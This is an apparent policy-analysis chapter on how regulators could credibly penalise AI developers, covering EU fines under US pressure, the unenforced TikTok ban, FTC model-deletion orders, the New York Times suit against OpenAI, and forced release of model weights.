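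### American pressure over European fines

The Commission also has to consider how the United States will respond. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month the US trade representative's office threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, naming firms such as SAP and Spotify. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

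The Commission fined X anyway, two years after opening the case. This is good evidence that fear of angering the US does not always prevent a penalty. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Commission set that fine before it had experienced the American response.

The threatened retaliation would fall on companies that had nothing to do with X, so European officials have to consider harm to others even when a fine would not cut off any user's service. The size of the fine may matter less than the choice of target, since Washington objected to what it saw as the EU punishing an American company for its speech policies. If a small fine provokes nearly the same response as a large one, officials may conclude that they should impose either a large fine or none.

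Newsit, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But the AI cases would be harder to portray as an attack on American business. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were investigating too, and California had sued OpenAI by mid-November. The federal government had taken two Anthropic models offline in June. A European fine for a breach that American prosecutors also condemn would be easier to defend than one over a disputed check mark design.

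The reaction to the first AI fine will help show how much American pressure influences the Commission. If Washington stays quiet and the Commission still keeps postponing a decision, American pressure is probably not the only reason. Evidence that the Commission reduced or delayed a fine during trade talks would support the opposite conclusion.

### A power to block training and releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to go further than either state. In an essay of 10 June 2026, he argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Two days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models.

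Amodei made a broader proposal on 30 November. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He suggested that the government have authority to block training as well as releases, and wrote that the only way to ensure universal compliance was "to mandate it in law". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) reports that he presented these measures as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws.

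Blocking a release harms customers less than withdrawing a model they already use. Blocking training would affect them even less, but suppliers and investors might object strongly. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and would still have to pay for machines it could not use for training, though it could use some of them to serve existing customers. Amodei said the company had recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, so a short pause is possible. A year-long ban would put officials under much more pressure to relent.

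David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) made a similar objection to Amodei's earlier essay, adding that large firms have more influence over common standards. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend half of it on them, while Anthropic currently earns that $50 million in under seven hours.

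The objection is strong if the same rules cover everyone, but a threshold would answer much of it. A federal bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and spending on AI, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download and modify them. A threshold based on a model's tested abilities would cover such models, but small developers would then need to pay for the tests.

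Amodei has a commercial interest in binding his rivals. If Anthropic alone delays a model, competitors can take its customers, whereas a law would make them wait too. His interest is a reason to examine the details of his proposal, but it does not show that the delay is unnecessary. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models could even help smaller rivals catch up.

A statutory power would also replace some of the informal power that officials already use. According to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House told Anthropic in the spring of 2026 not to give more companies access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis was unclear. The policy analyst Neil Chilson warned that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. A law could require published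 tests, written reasons and a quick appeal, which would give careful developers more assurance.

It would still matter who enforces the law. The Trahan and Obernolte bill contains an emergency shutdown power, but it assigns enforcement to a single official in the Commerce Department and permanently overrides state laws. thezvi notes that if that official chose not to act, nobody else could. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why it helps to have a second authority that can proceed when the first hesitates. Congress could keep that safeguard by giving the federal government the power to block releases and leaving states free to seek fines.

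## The TikTok ban that was law but not enforced

A 2024 federal law banned the popular video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. The law gave one official the power to enforce the ban. People who worry about weak threats often suggest writing the sanction and a fixed date into statute, as Congress did here, so that officials have less to decide. ByteDance missed the deadline, but the government put off enforcement for a year and does not appear to have collected any penalty.

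### The Act and its $5,000 penalty

Lawmakers feared that hostile governments could use such apps to gather data on Americans, spy on them and spread propaganda, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417*. The Act bars app stores from distributing or updating TikTok and other companies from hosting it, but does not punish users (text in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, 2024).

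ByteDance had 270 days to sell. The law let the president decide whether a sale qualified, and required the sale to end any working relationship between ByteDance and the American business, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

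A company that breaks the ban can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who reached or updated the app as a result. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing by people who are challenging the government's conduct, puts the number of American users at about 170 million, so the theoretical maximum is

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

No single company would be likely to owe the full $850 billion, since each is liable only for the users it served unlawfully, and a court could set a much lower sum. But an app store has little reason to take the risk. If Apple served half the users, its maximum penalty would be $425 billion. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that is an expected loss of $425 million, and TikTok is only one of the many apps from which Apple earns commission.

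### Almost four weeks off the app stores

TikTok argued that the Act violated free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. President Biden's administration, which had three days left, said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump.

On the evening of 18 January, TikTok cut off its American users, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. TikTok restored the service the next day, after Trump promised an order to protect the companies that worked with it. The Act also bans hosting, so the companies that helped restore TikTok were relying on a promise from Trump before he was president.

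Apple and Google were more cautious. Trump signed his order on 20 January, and ten days later the Justice Department told both companies that it would take no action over anything they did before 5 April. They still kept the app out of their stores, and both wrote back to the department. On 11 February the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi (2025), told them in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims it might have had against them for that period. The app returned to both stores two days later.

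The threat therefore deterred Apple and Google, two of the world's largest companies, for almost four weeks, even though the president had told prosecutors not to enforce the law. A promise not to punish has the same weakness as a threat to punish, because whoever makes it may later prefer to break it. The companies apparently wanted an assurance that was harder to reverse than a statement of current policy. Bondi's letter was a precommitment not to punish them, the opposite of what Congress had intended.

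### A year of delays

Trump delayed enforcement five times, for 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days, according to Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026). Together, these overlapping delays covered just over a year, about four times the single extension the Act allows. He had little basis for using that extension in January 2025, because nobody had yet signed a binding agreement to sell.

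Bondi gave a broader justification in letters dated 5 April, which the Department of Justice (2025) later released. Trump had decided that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties. Bondi concluded that the Act, properly read, did not limit his powers in those areas, and that the companies had therefore not violated it. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters during the delays, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

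Presidents have declined to enforce laws before. The journalist Charlie Savage compares the letters with the Obama administration's policy of deferring some deportations. Obama officials said they could revoke the reprieve and did not claim it made anyone's presence lawful. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objects that the Act is too clear to contain the exception Bondi found in it, and that Congress has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce. He also thinks the waivers would probably not bind a later administration.

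It is less certain that officials spared TikTok because it was too important to sanction. Bondi wrote that the president wanted to keep TikTok available to the millions of Americans who used it, which is a concern about collateral harm. Biden's reluctance to act fits that explanation too, although having so little time left in office gave him an easy excuse not to act. But TikTok was important mostly because it was popular. Its users could find short videos on Instagram and YouTube, and a ban would not have stopped a hospital or a bank from working.

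Critics suspect favouritism. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026) reports allegations that some of the eventual buyers had close ties to Trump and had at times enriched him. Officials could have had both motives. If favouritism was the stronger one, the case is better evidence for the value of political connections than for the protection that size gives.

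The last delay was due to end on 23 January 2026, as Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty* notes. The day before, TikTok announced that a new joint venture had taken over its American business. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX took 15% each.

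### Why nobody compelled enforcement

The Act names only the Attorney General as its enforcer, and American courts rarely order a prosecutor to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, partly because the agency must choose how to spend limited resources. The Court said a statute could overcome this presumption by telling the agency how to use its powers, but it did not decide what would happen if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its duties.

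The TikTok Act gives challengers a better argument than most laws do, because it provides that the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall" pursue enforcement if she finds one. But the duty to pursue enforcement depends on her own finding. Bondi concluded that the companies had committed no violation, so that duty never arose.

Challengers also need standing, meaning they must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Rival companies were the obvious candidates to sue, since TikTok competes with them for users and advertising. Meta, which owns Instagram, does not appear to have sued. Google owns YouTube, but it had received one of Bondi's waivers. The first challenge to the joint venture came from two software engineers who owned shares in Meta and Google's parent company. A former TikTok employee joined them later.

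The government argues that shareholders cannot sue over an injury to their company and that these losses were speculative, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026). It also argues that the challengers sued too late, because the Act gives them 90 days and the government counts from 25 September 2025, 161 days before the suit. The challengers count from the closing of the deal, 42 days before the suit. In July 2026 the court put off the government's motion to dismiss until it hears the whole case, and it does not appear to have ruled by mid-November.

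Even if the challengers win, little might change. They want the court to declare the delays and the deal unlawful and to order the Attorney General to investigate. The Attorney General could comply and again find no violation. CNA's *Trump, Bondi face lawsuit over approval of ByteDance TikTok US asset sale* (2026) reports that the suit does not seek a ban, so it could succeed without anyone carrying out the original threat.

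The 90-day limit does not apply to the government's own claims for penalties. The general federal limit for those is five years, so the government could sue until February 2030 over Apple's decision to restore the app in February 2025. The next president takes office in January 2029, which leaves a new Attorney General about a year to bring that claim and longer for later conduct. Apple would reply that it had relied on a previous Attorney General's written assurance, and a court might well think it unfair to punish the company for doing so. A small chance of a very large penalty therefore remains.

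### The argument that delay forced a sale

The delays are easier to defend if Congress wanted a sale more than a ban. The Act supports that reading, since it lifts the ban if a qualifying sale takes place even after the deadline. Closing TikTok in January 2025 would have caused all the collateral harm at once and might have ended the negotiations.

ByteDance did concede more than it had before the law. In 2023 it had offered, under a plan called Project Texas, to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. According to Fortune (2026), the joint venture largely follows that plan, and the key difference is ownership. Trump never asked ByteDance to treat the law as no longer in force, and each delay lasted only a few months, so the company had some reason to keep negotiating.

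ByteDance probably did not give up everything the Act demanded, though. It still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, even though the Act bars cooperation over the algorithm. The Act leaves it to the president to decide whether a deal meets its terms, and Trump has declared that this one does, but the challengers want the court to decide whether he was right.

Nobody can be sure that prompt enforcement would have produced a better deal. ByteDance let the deadline pass after the Supreme Court ruled against it. It may have been unwilling to sell on any terms, or it may have expected Trump to rescue it, in which case the threat failed because ByteDance doubted it would be enforced. Records of the company's deliberations that January would help settle the question.

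Delay creates another time inconsistency problem, and its harm cannot be seen in the TikTok negotiations themselves. Other companies saw a statutory deadline become the start of a year of bargaining, and they may treat the next deadline the same way.

### What a firmer law would need

Congress limited the president's formal power to extend the deadline but left him in control of the only enforcer, so he could delay the ban without using that power. A firmer law could provide that letters from the Attorney General give no protection against penalties, or that only Congress can suspend the penalties. Either rule would have made it much harder to reassure Apple's lawyers. Such rules would also make a mistaken ban harder to lift, so they suit violations that are easy to define and prove.

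The law made a better choice in penalizing app stores. Apple and Google had much less at stake than ByteDance, so they obeyed quickly. A ban on an AI model could likewise penalize the cloud companies that run it, but they would have more reason to resist because Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Congress used to keep enforcement out of the president's control by assigning it to an independent agency whose leaders he could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for FTC members, 6–3. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the protection is now unlikely to survive at other commissions that make binding rules, decide cases or sue companies. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection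 for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI regulator could not claim.

The ruling matters for the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic because Trump can now dismiss commissioners who pursue it further than he likes. Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, but such rules usually make punishment harder. They would help more if they applied to leniency. For example, penalties could build up automatically unless a supermajority of commissioners voted to suspend them. A president who dismissed the commissioners opposed to suspension might then leave too few members for a vote. Someone would still have to collect the penalties in court, and if that were the Attorney General, the president would regain control.

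Private suits could avoid that problem, but Congress cannot let just anyone sue, because federal courts require plaintiffs to have suffered an injury. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, gives private people standing by letting them sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds, but the government can usually have these suits dismissed. If Congress let customers or competitors sue for damages for their own losses, the president would find those suits harder to block, but they would be of little use against a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone.

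State attorneys general do not answer to the president. If the TikTok Act had let them sue for the same penalties, Apple would have needed assurances from dozens of officials in both parties, and one refusal might have kept the app out of its store. But no single official could then promise a company that it was safe once it had complied. Congress could deal with this by letting a company ask a court to certify its compliance and making the certificate binding on every enforcer.

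## Ordering a company to delete its model

A deletion order requires a company to destroy a trained model and usually the unlawful data used to train it. No one can use a model after it is deleted, whereas TikTok's owner could keep the app running in the United States by selling it. The FTC has issued deletion orders since 2019, and the New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models.

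A company that deleted only the unlawful data would keep most of its gain, because the trained model would still work and could reproduce parts of that data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. The FTC's orders therefore cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. The company may still train a replacement on lawful data.

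### The FTC's orders

| Company | Violation | What it had to destroy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Harvested Facebook users' personal data by deception and used it to target advertisements | The data and any algorithms or equations derived from it | A political consultancy, already bankrupt |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of its photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | The photos and the models it had trained on them | A start-up whose app about 12 million people had installed |
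| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | The data and any models trained on it | Revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2021 |
| Rite Aid (2023, final order 2024) | Used biased face recognition that mistook customers for criminals | Customers' images and any models derived from them | About 2,000 pharmacies, in bankruptcy proceedings |

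The two larger companies did not depend on the models they lost, since WW sold weight-loss programmes and Rite Aid sold medicines. Few customers depended on the models either. Cambridge Analytica had closed in 2018, and in 2020 Everalbum shut its photo app and Rite Aid stopped using face recognition. The FTC could therefore order deletion in these cases with almost no harm to others.

The FTC put similar terms into later orders against the education company Edmodo, the antivirus maker Avast and the data brokers X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, the last two in January 2025. It also used them in 2023 against the camera maker Ring, which Amazon owns, so the FTC can order deletion even when a company has a giant parent. But the order let Ring keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible".

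Amazon itself got easier terms that year. The FTC accused it of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant and training voice recognition on them. Amazon did not have to delete any existing model, and only had to stop building or improving models with recordings it should have deleted. Texas asked for deletion in a face recognition case against Meta but settled for $1.4 billion without it, according to Roberts's *Disgorgement & Destruction* (2026).

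This looks like leniency towards large companies, but the evidence is thin. The FTC also did not require model deletion in its 2025 case against Cognosphere, a video game company that few people would consider indispensable. Settlement terms also depend on bargaining, and Amazon could afford longer litigation than Edmodo could. No company that received a deletion order challenged it in court, and Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on the remedy when he wrote.

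Roberts connects the FTC's interest in deletion to an April 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which stopped the agency from using its injunction power to recover unlawful profits. The law professor Margot Kaminski, in a review for Jotwell, also suspects that commissioners were trying to replace the enforcement tools they had lost. The ruling may explain why deletion orders became more frequent, but not why they began, because the Cambridge Analytica order came before it. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC can still order deletion after the ruling because the remedy is forward-looking and involves no payment.

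### The case for deletion

A company that is fined still keeps its model. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google kept an algorithm that the data had made more valuable. Deletion removes that gain and ends any harm the model is still doing. It also means the regulator doesn't have to estimate the gain or the harm in dollars, which is especially hard with privacy. Courts often decline to put a dollar value on lost privacy, so a victim may prove a violation and still receive no damages.

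Supporters add that a company can't write deletion off as a business cost. Anthropic could easily absorb California's maximum fine, but a company whose only product is its model has nothing left to sell if it must delete it. FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter wrote that the orders should convince companies that collecting data illegally was "not worth it".

The argument is weaker when a company can replace the model. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $78 million, roughly what OpenAI took in every two days in 2025. If OpenAI had to delete GPT-4 today, it would still have newer models to sell. Deletion is therefore hardest on a company that has only one model or has to delete all of them.

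### Wilf-Townsend's objection

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule. A single unlawful item in the training data condemns the whole model, however little that item contributed. His main example is Shakespeare. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million. Their share of the data is

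1.18 million ÷ 13 trillion = 0.000009%

If training on Shakespeare's works had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, even though the model would write code and translate about as well without them. A single unlawful 500-word blog post would have the same result. As a rough estimate, if every token contributed equally to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, Shakespeare's works would account for about $77,000.

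For this reason Wilf-Townsend rejects the FTC's other name for the remedy, "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer hand over only the profit that came from the wrong. He accepts that the early orders were plausibly fair, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built their models largely on unlawful data. He is more worried about private lawsuits against developers of very large models. Anyone with a small claim could threaten such a company's existence and demand a settlement far above the actual loss, and some useful models might never be built.

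One reply is that penalties should exceed the harm when regulators miss most violations. If they catch one in ten, a penalty of ten times the harm restores the incentive to obey. Wilf-Townsend agrees, but ten times $77,000 is $770,000, still less than $1 million. Judges may also balk at a penalty so far out of proportion to the harm, like the juries Becker mentioned.

He would have a judge first roughly estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. Otherwise the judge should consider how culpable the company was, compare the hardship to each side and to the public, and ask whether a milder order would work.

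He compares the harder cases to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small, removing it would be expensive and the builder didn't know about it. A developer resembles that builder if it bought a huge dataset in good faith, but not if it ignored repeated warnings.

Kaminski objects that valuing the data brings back the problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough. For example, John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* clearly accounts for little of GPT-4's value. The estimate is much harder when a company adapts a lawful general model with a small amount of unlawful but very useful data, such as medical records.

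### Unlawful data and harmful use

A model can also be dangerous when all its training data is lawful. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) argues that regulators have been using one name for two remedies. The first is deleting a model to take away what a company gained from unlawfully obtained data, even if the model harms nobody. The second is deleting a model because its use hurts people. Like a product recall, this depends on the hazard and does not require proof of wrongdoing.

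The FTC objected mainly to how Rite Aid used face recognition, but its deletion order covered models derived from the images the company had collected. Because the system came from an outside supplier, the model that misidentified customers may not have been derived from those images.

The distinction affects when a repair should be enough. If a developer fixes a model that helps hackers, the reason for a recall disappears. The Commerce Department similarly lifted its controls after Anthropic improved Fable 5's safeguards. But if the developer trained the model on stolen data, improving the safeguards still leaves it with the benefit of that data. Kaminski notes in her account of Lee's article that recalls range from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production with refunds.

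Lee concludes that deletion is often a poor fit for either purpose. Many businesses may have built products on the same model, and they would lose it even though they did nothing wrong. The wrongdoer, perhaps a company that supplied the data, may lose nothing.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's models

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train their models. It wants damages and the destruction of every GPT model and training set that contains its work. Under the Copyright Act, a court "may" order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

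The court let the main claims proceed in March 2025 (OPB, *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*, 2025). It dismissed some others in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Axios expected any trial to take place in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026).

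If the Times wins, Wilf-Townsend's test would probably not lead to deletion. The Times and the other news publishers suing alongside it claim a total of 10.8 million works. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the works contain 10.8 billion tokens, or about 0.08% of GPT-4's reported training data. News may be worth more per token than most text, but it would have to be worth hundreds of times more to account for most of the model's value.

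The evidence on culpability is more mixed. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. But two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them, so a company can hardly have been certain that it was breaking the law.

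The parties also disagree about the continuing harm. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, but at that rate a service with 500 million chats a day would still produce 600 verbatim outputs a day. The Times is at least as concerned about readers who read a chatbot's summary of the news and never visit the newspaper's website. Digiday reports that Microsoft recorded click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News that were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its search engine.

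The proportionality objection would be weaker if authors and publishers together showed that most of the training text was used unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion might then be justified. But it would harm ChatGPT's users just as much, and a judge would still have to weigh that harm.

The US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September. It argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use and that rules that make AI development much harder threaten national security. A footnote adds that a "tiny sliver" of copied outputs could not justify a remedy that cuts off use of the models generally.

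This is direct evidence that officials will argue against a severe remedy because of AI's strategic value. It is weaker evidence that they are protecting OpenAI for its size, because the same arguments would help a small developer and the department warned that licensing fees would favour the largest technology companies. Judge Stein is free to disagree with the department.

### Why the threat weakens as the user base grows

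Suppose losing a model costs each user $20 in time and trouble, and the regulator places a $200 million value on the example a deletion would set. Deleting the model of an app with 100,000 users would do $2 million of collateral harm, so the regulator would order it. For an app with 500 million users, the harm would be $10 billion, so the regulator would not. Rivals that could take over quickly would reduce the cost per user, but it would have to fall below 40 cents to make deleting the larger app's model worthwhile.

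In an American court, a developer can also use this harm as a legal defence. A judge deciding whether to grant a permanent injunction considers whether the plaintiff's injury is irreparable, whether money would be inadequate compensation, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. A developer whose model runs in thousands of hospitals has a strong argument that deletion would harm the public, and the argument gets stronger as more hospitals adopt the model. A judge who refuses to order deletion for this reason is applying the law correctly, which makes the refusal easier to predict.

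A private plaintiff can sell its right to enforce a deletion order, which the FTC can't easily do. If OpenAI valued its models at $100 billion and the Times valued their destruction at $1 billion, both would gain from any payment between those amounts. The models would survive, and customers would notice no change. A deletion order won by a private plaintiff can therefore work like a very large fine, with little harm to others. Roberts suggests that plaintiffs may want the remedy mainly to force negotiations, and she recommends licensing.

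But the bargain can fail. If a dozen plaintiffs each held such an order, each would have a reason to sign last and demand the most. A judge may also refuse to let a plaintiff collect so much more than it lost. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC should be more careful with deletion because it can't strike this kind of bargain. If the agency took money to let a company keep an unlawful model, it would be selling permission to profit from lawbreaking.

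### Milder orders and how to check them

A court could let a developer keep its model until a deadline while it trains a clean replacement. Customers would keep their service, and the company would pay for a new training run. Inspectors could compare the new training data with a list of excluded works and check computing records to confirm that the run took place. They would find it harder to trace copies of those works on other websites. The company could also transfer much of the old model's ability to the new one by training it on the old model's outputs, so the order would have to forbid that.

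A regulator could also order deletion after a delay and ban new customers in the meantime. If 30% of the remaining users left each month, only about 7 million of the 500 million would be left after a year. The collateral harm in the example would fall from $10 billion to about $140 million, and the regulator would be willing to carry out the order. But customers will leave only if they expect the deadline to hold, and after TikTok's five reprieves, many might wait.

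Deleting one version is easier for customers, since developers regularly retire old models. It may also be all a court can order. In the parallel case that book authors brought against OpenAI, Judge Stein limited the claims to models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini, according to Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*. An order to delete only those models would be a credible threat but a weak deterrent, because it would harm OpenAI so little.

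Outsiders can check that a company has stopped offering a version of its model, but they can't prove that it destroyed every copy of the weights. The FTC usually relies on a sworn statement, and whoever signs it can be prosecuted for lying. Secretly serving an old model to millions of people would take a lot of computing power and be hard to hide, but a company could much more easily conceal using a hidden copy to help train a successor. Like a market ban, a deletion order can't reach copies of weights that a developer has already published. Some writers would rather see an offender's model published than destroyed.

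The narrowest order would require the company to remove only particular data from its model. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model to remove specific information, but Wilf-Townsend reports that current methods do this imperfectly and make the model worse. Testers can show that unlearning failed by getting the model to repeat the material. If they can't, a prompt they haven't tried might still produce it.

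A limit on what the model produces is easier to verify. The company could add filters, and the court could set a maximum rate of copying, such as one verbatim article in 10 million chats. If testers examine n randomly chosen chats and find no copying, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ n

They would need 30 million clean chats to confirm the limit. These might be hard to get, since OpenAI fought the Times's demand for 20 million user conversations on privacy grounds before complying with a court order. The filter would also let OpenAI keep whatever it gained from the articles, so the court would have to recover those gains separately in money.

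## Ordering a company to release its model after a severe violation

As a penalty for a severe violation, an authority could order a company to publish a model's weights, and perhaps its code. This penalty, called mandated open-sourcing, would end the company's exclusive control of the model. Unlike a deletion order, it would leave the model running for customers who may depend on it. No authority appears to have imposed it on an AI developer, and the AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not provide for it.

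### Who has proposed it

Little has been published in favor of forced release as a penalty. *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* (Straub, 2023) appears to make the fullest case. Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, proposed "public release disgorgement" as an alternative to the FTC's deletion orders. He points out that when the Securities and Exchange Commission takes an insider trader's profits, it doesn't burn the money, which he considers equivalent to deleting an algorithm. He argues that after a violation has already harmed the public, deletion also deprives the public of whatever good the algorithm could have done.

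Straub thinks release might deter companies more than deletion does. Employees who remember how they built a deleted algorithm can build another and recover the company's lead, but they can't recover that lead once competitors have the algorithm too.

He devotes only a few paragraphs to how release would work. He suggests that the FTC make companies give the algorithm and supporting materials to non-profits and government agencies, but his argument about deterrence requires competitors to get them too. His examples are companies such as WW, which had collected children's data unlawfully. He would still have algorithms deleted if they offer no public benefit, but he doesn't discuss algorithms that would be dangerous if released.

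Other recent proposals for openness have purposes other than punishing companies for breaking the law. *Position* (2025) would require every frontier laboratory to publish a small "analog" of its large model for outside researchers to study, whether or not the laboratory had broken a rule. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and application makers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) would turn the two companies into national laboratories if they failed financially.

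### From violation to release

A law would have to specify what triggers release, who decides that a violation has occurred, what the company hands over, who receives it and when. A false safety report would be a fairly easy trigger to prove, but it may be a poor measure of how much harm the company did. A breach that causes $1 billion of damage is clearly severe, but establishing who was at fault takes much longer.

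Even paperwork violations can be hard to establish. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reports a dispute over whether the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. If a court wrongly ruled against OpenAI in such a case, an order to publish the model would do the company far more lasting damage than a $1 million fine.

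The order must also define "release". *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes release (giving others the weights and code) from deployment (running a service that uses them). A court could order release without restricting deployment, so ChatGPT, for example, would keep working.

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model). If an order covered only the weights, recipients might be unable to run a model with an unusual design, so the order should also cover the code needed to run it. The system prompts would help recipients reproduce the product's behaviour. The training code and data are more valuable to a rival because they would help it build the next model, but the data may contain personal information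 or other people's copyrighted work. Straub would remove personal data before release, or let only researchers see data that can't be cleaned.

### Whom release spares and whom it hurts

Releasing the model would harm users much less than deleting it, because the service would stay on. In the earlier example of an app with 500 million users, deletion caused them $10 billion worth of lost time and trouble. Release would cause almost none. If the company later closed its service, users could get the same model elsewhere. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Fortune (2025) that businesses value open models partly because they can run them on different cloud platforms or on their own machines.

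However, most users could not run a frontier model themselves. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte. The model would fill 2,000 gigabytes, so one working copy would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A large hospital could rent that many, but serving hundreds of millions of people would take far more. *Open for Business* (2023) found that even when a model is open, only organizations with significant resources, almost always companies, can deploy large systems at scale.

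In practice, customers would rely on the big cloud companies to run the released model, since they already run frontier models and could quickly add another. But cloud companies that have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic might not welcome an order against that developer, because their shares would lose value even as they gained business from hosting the model.

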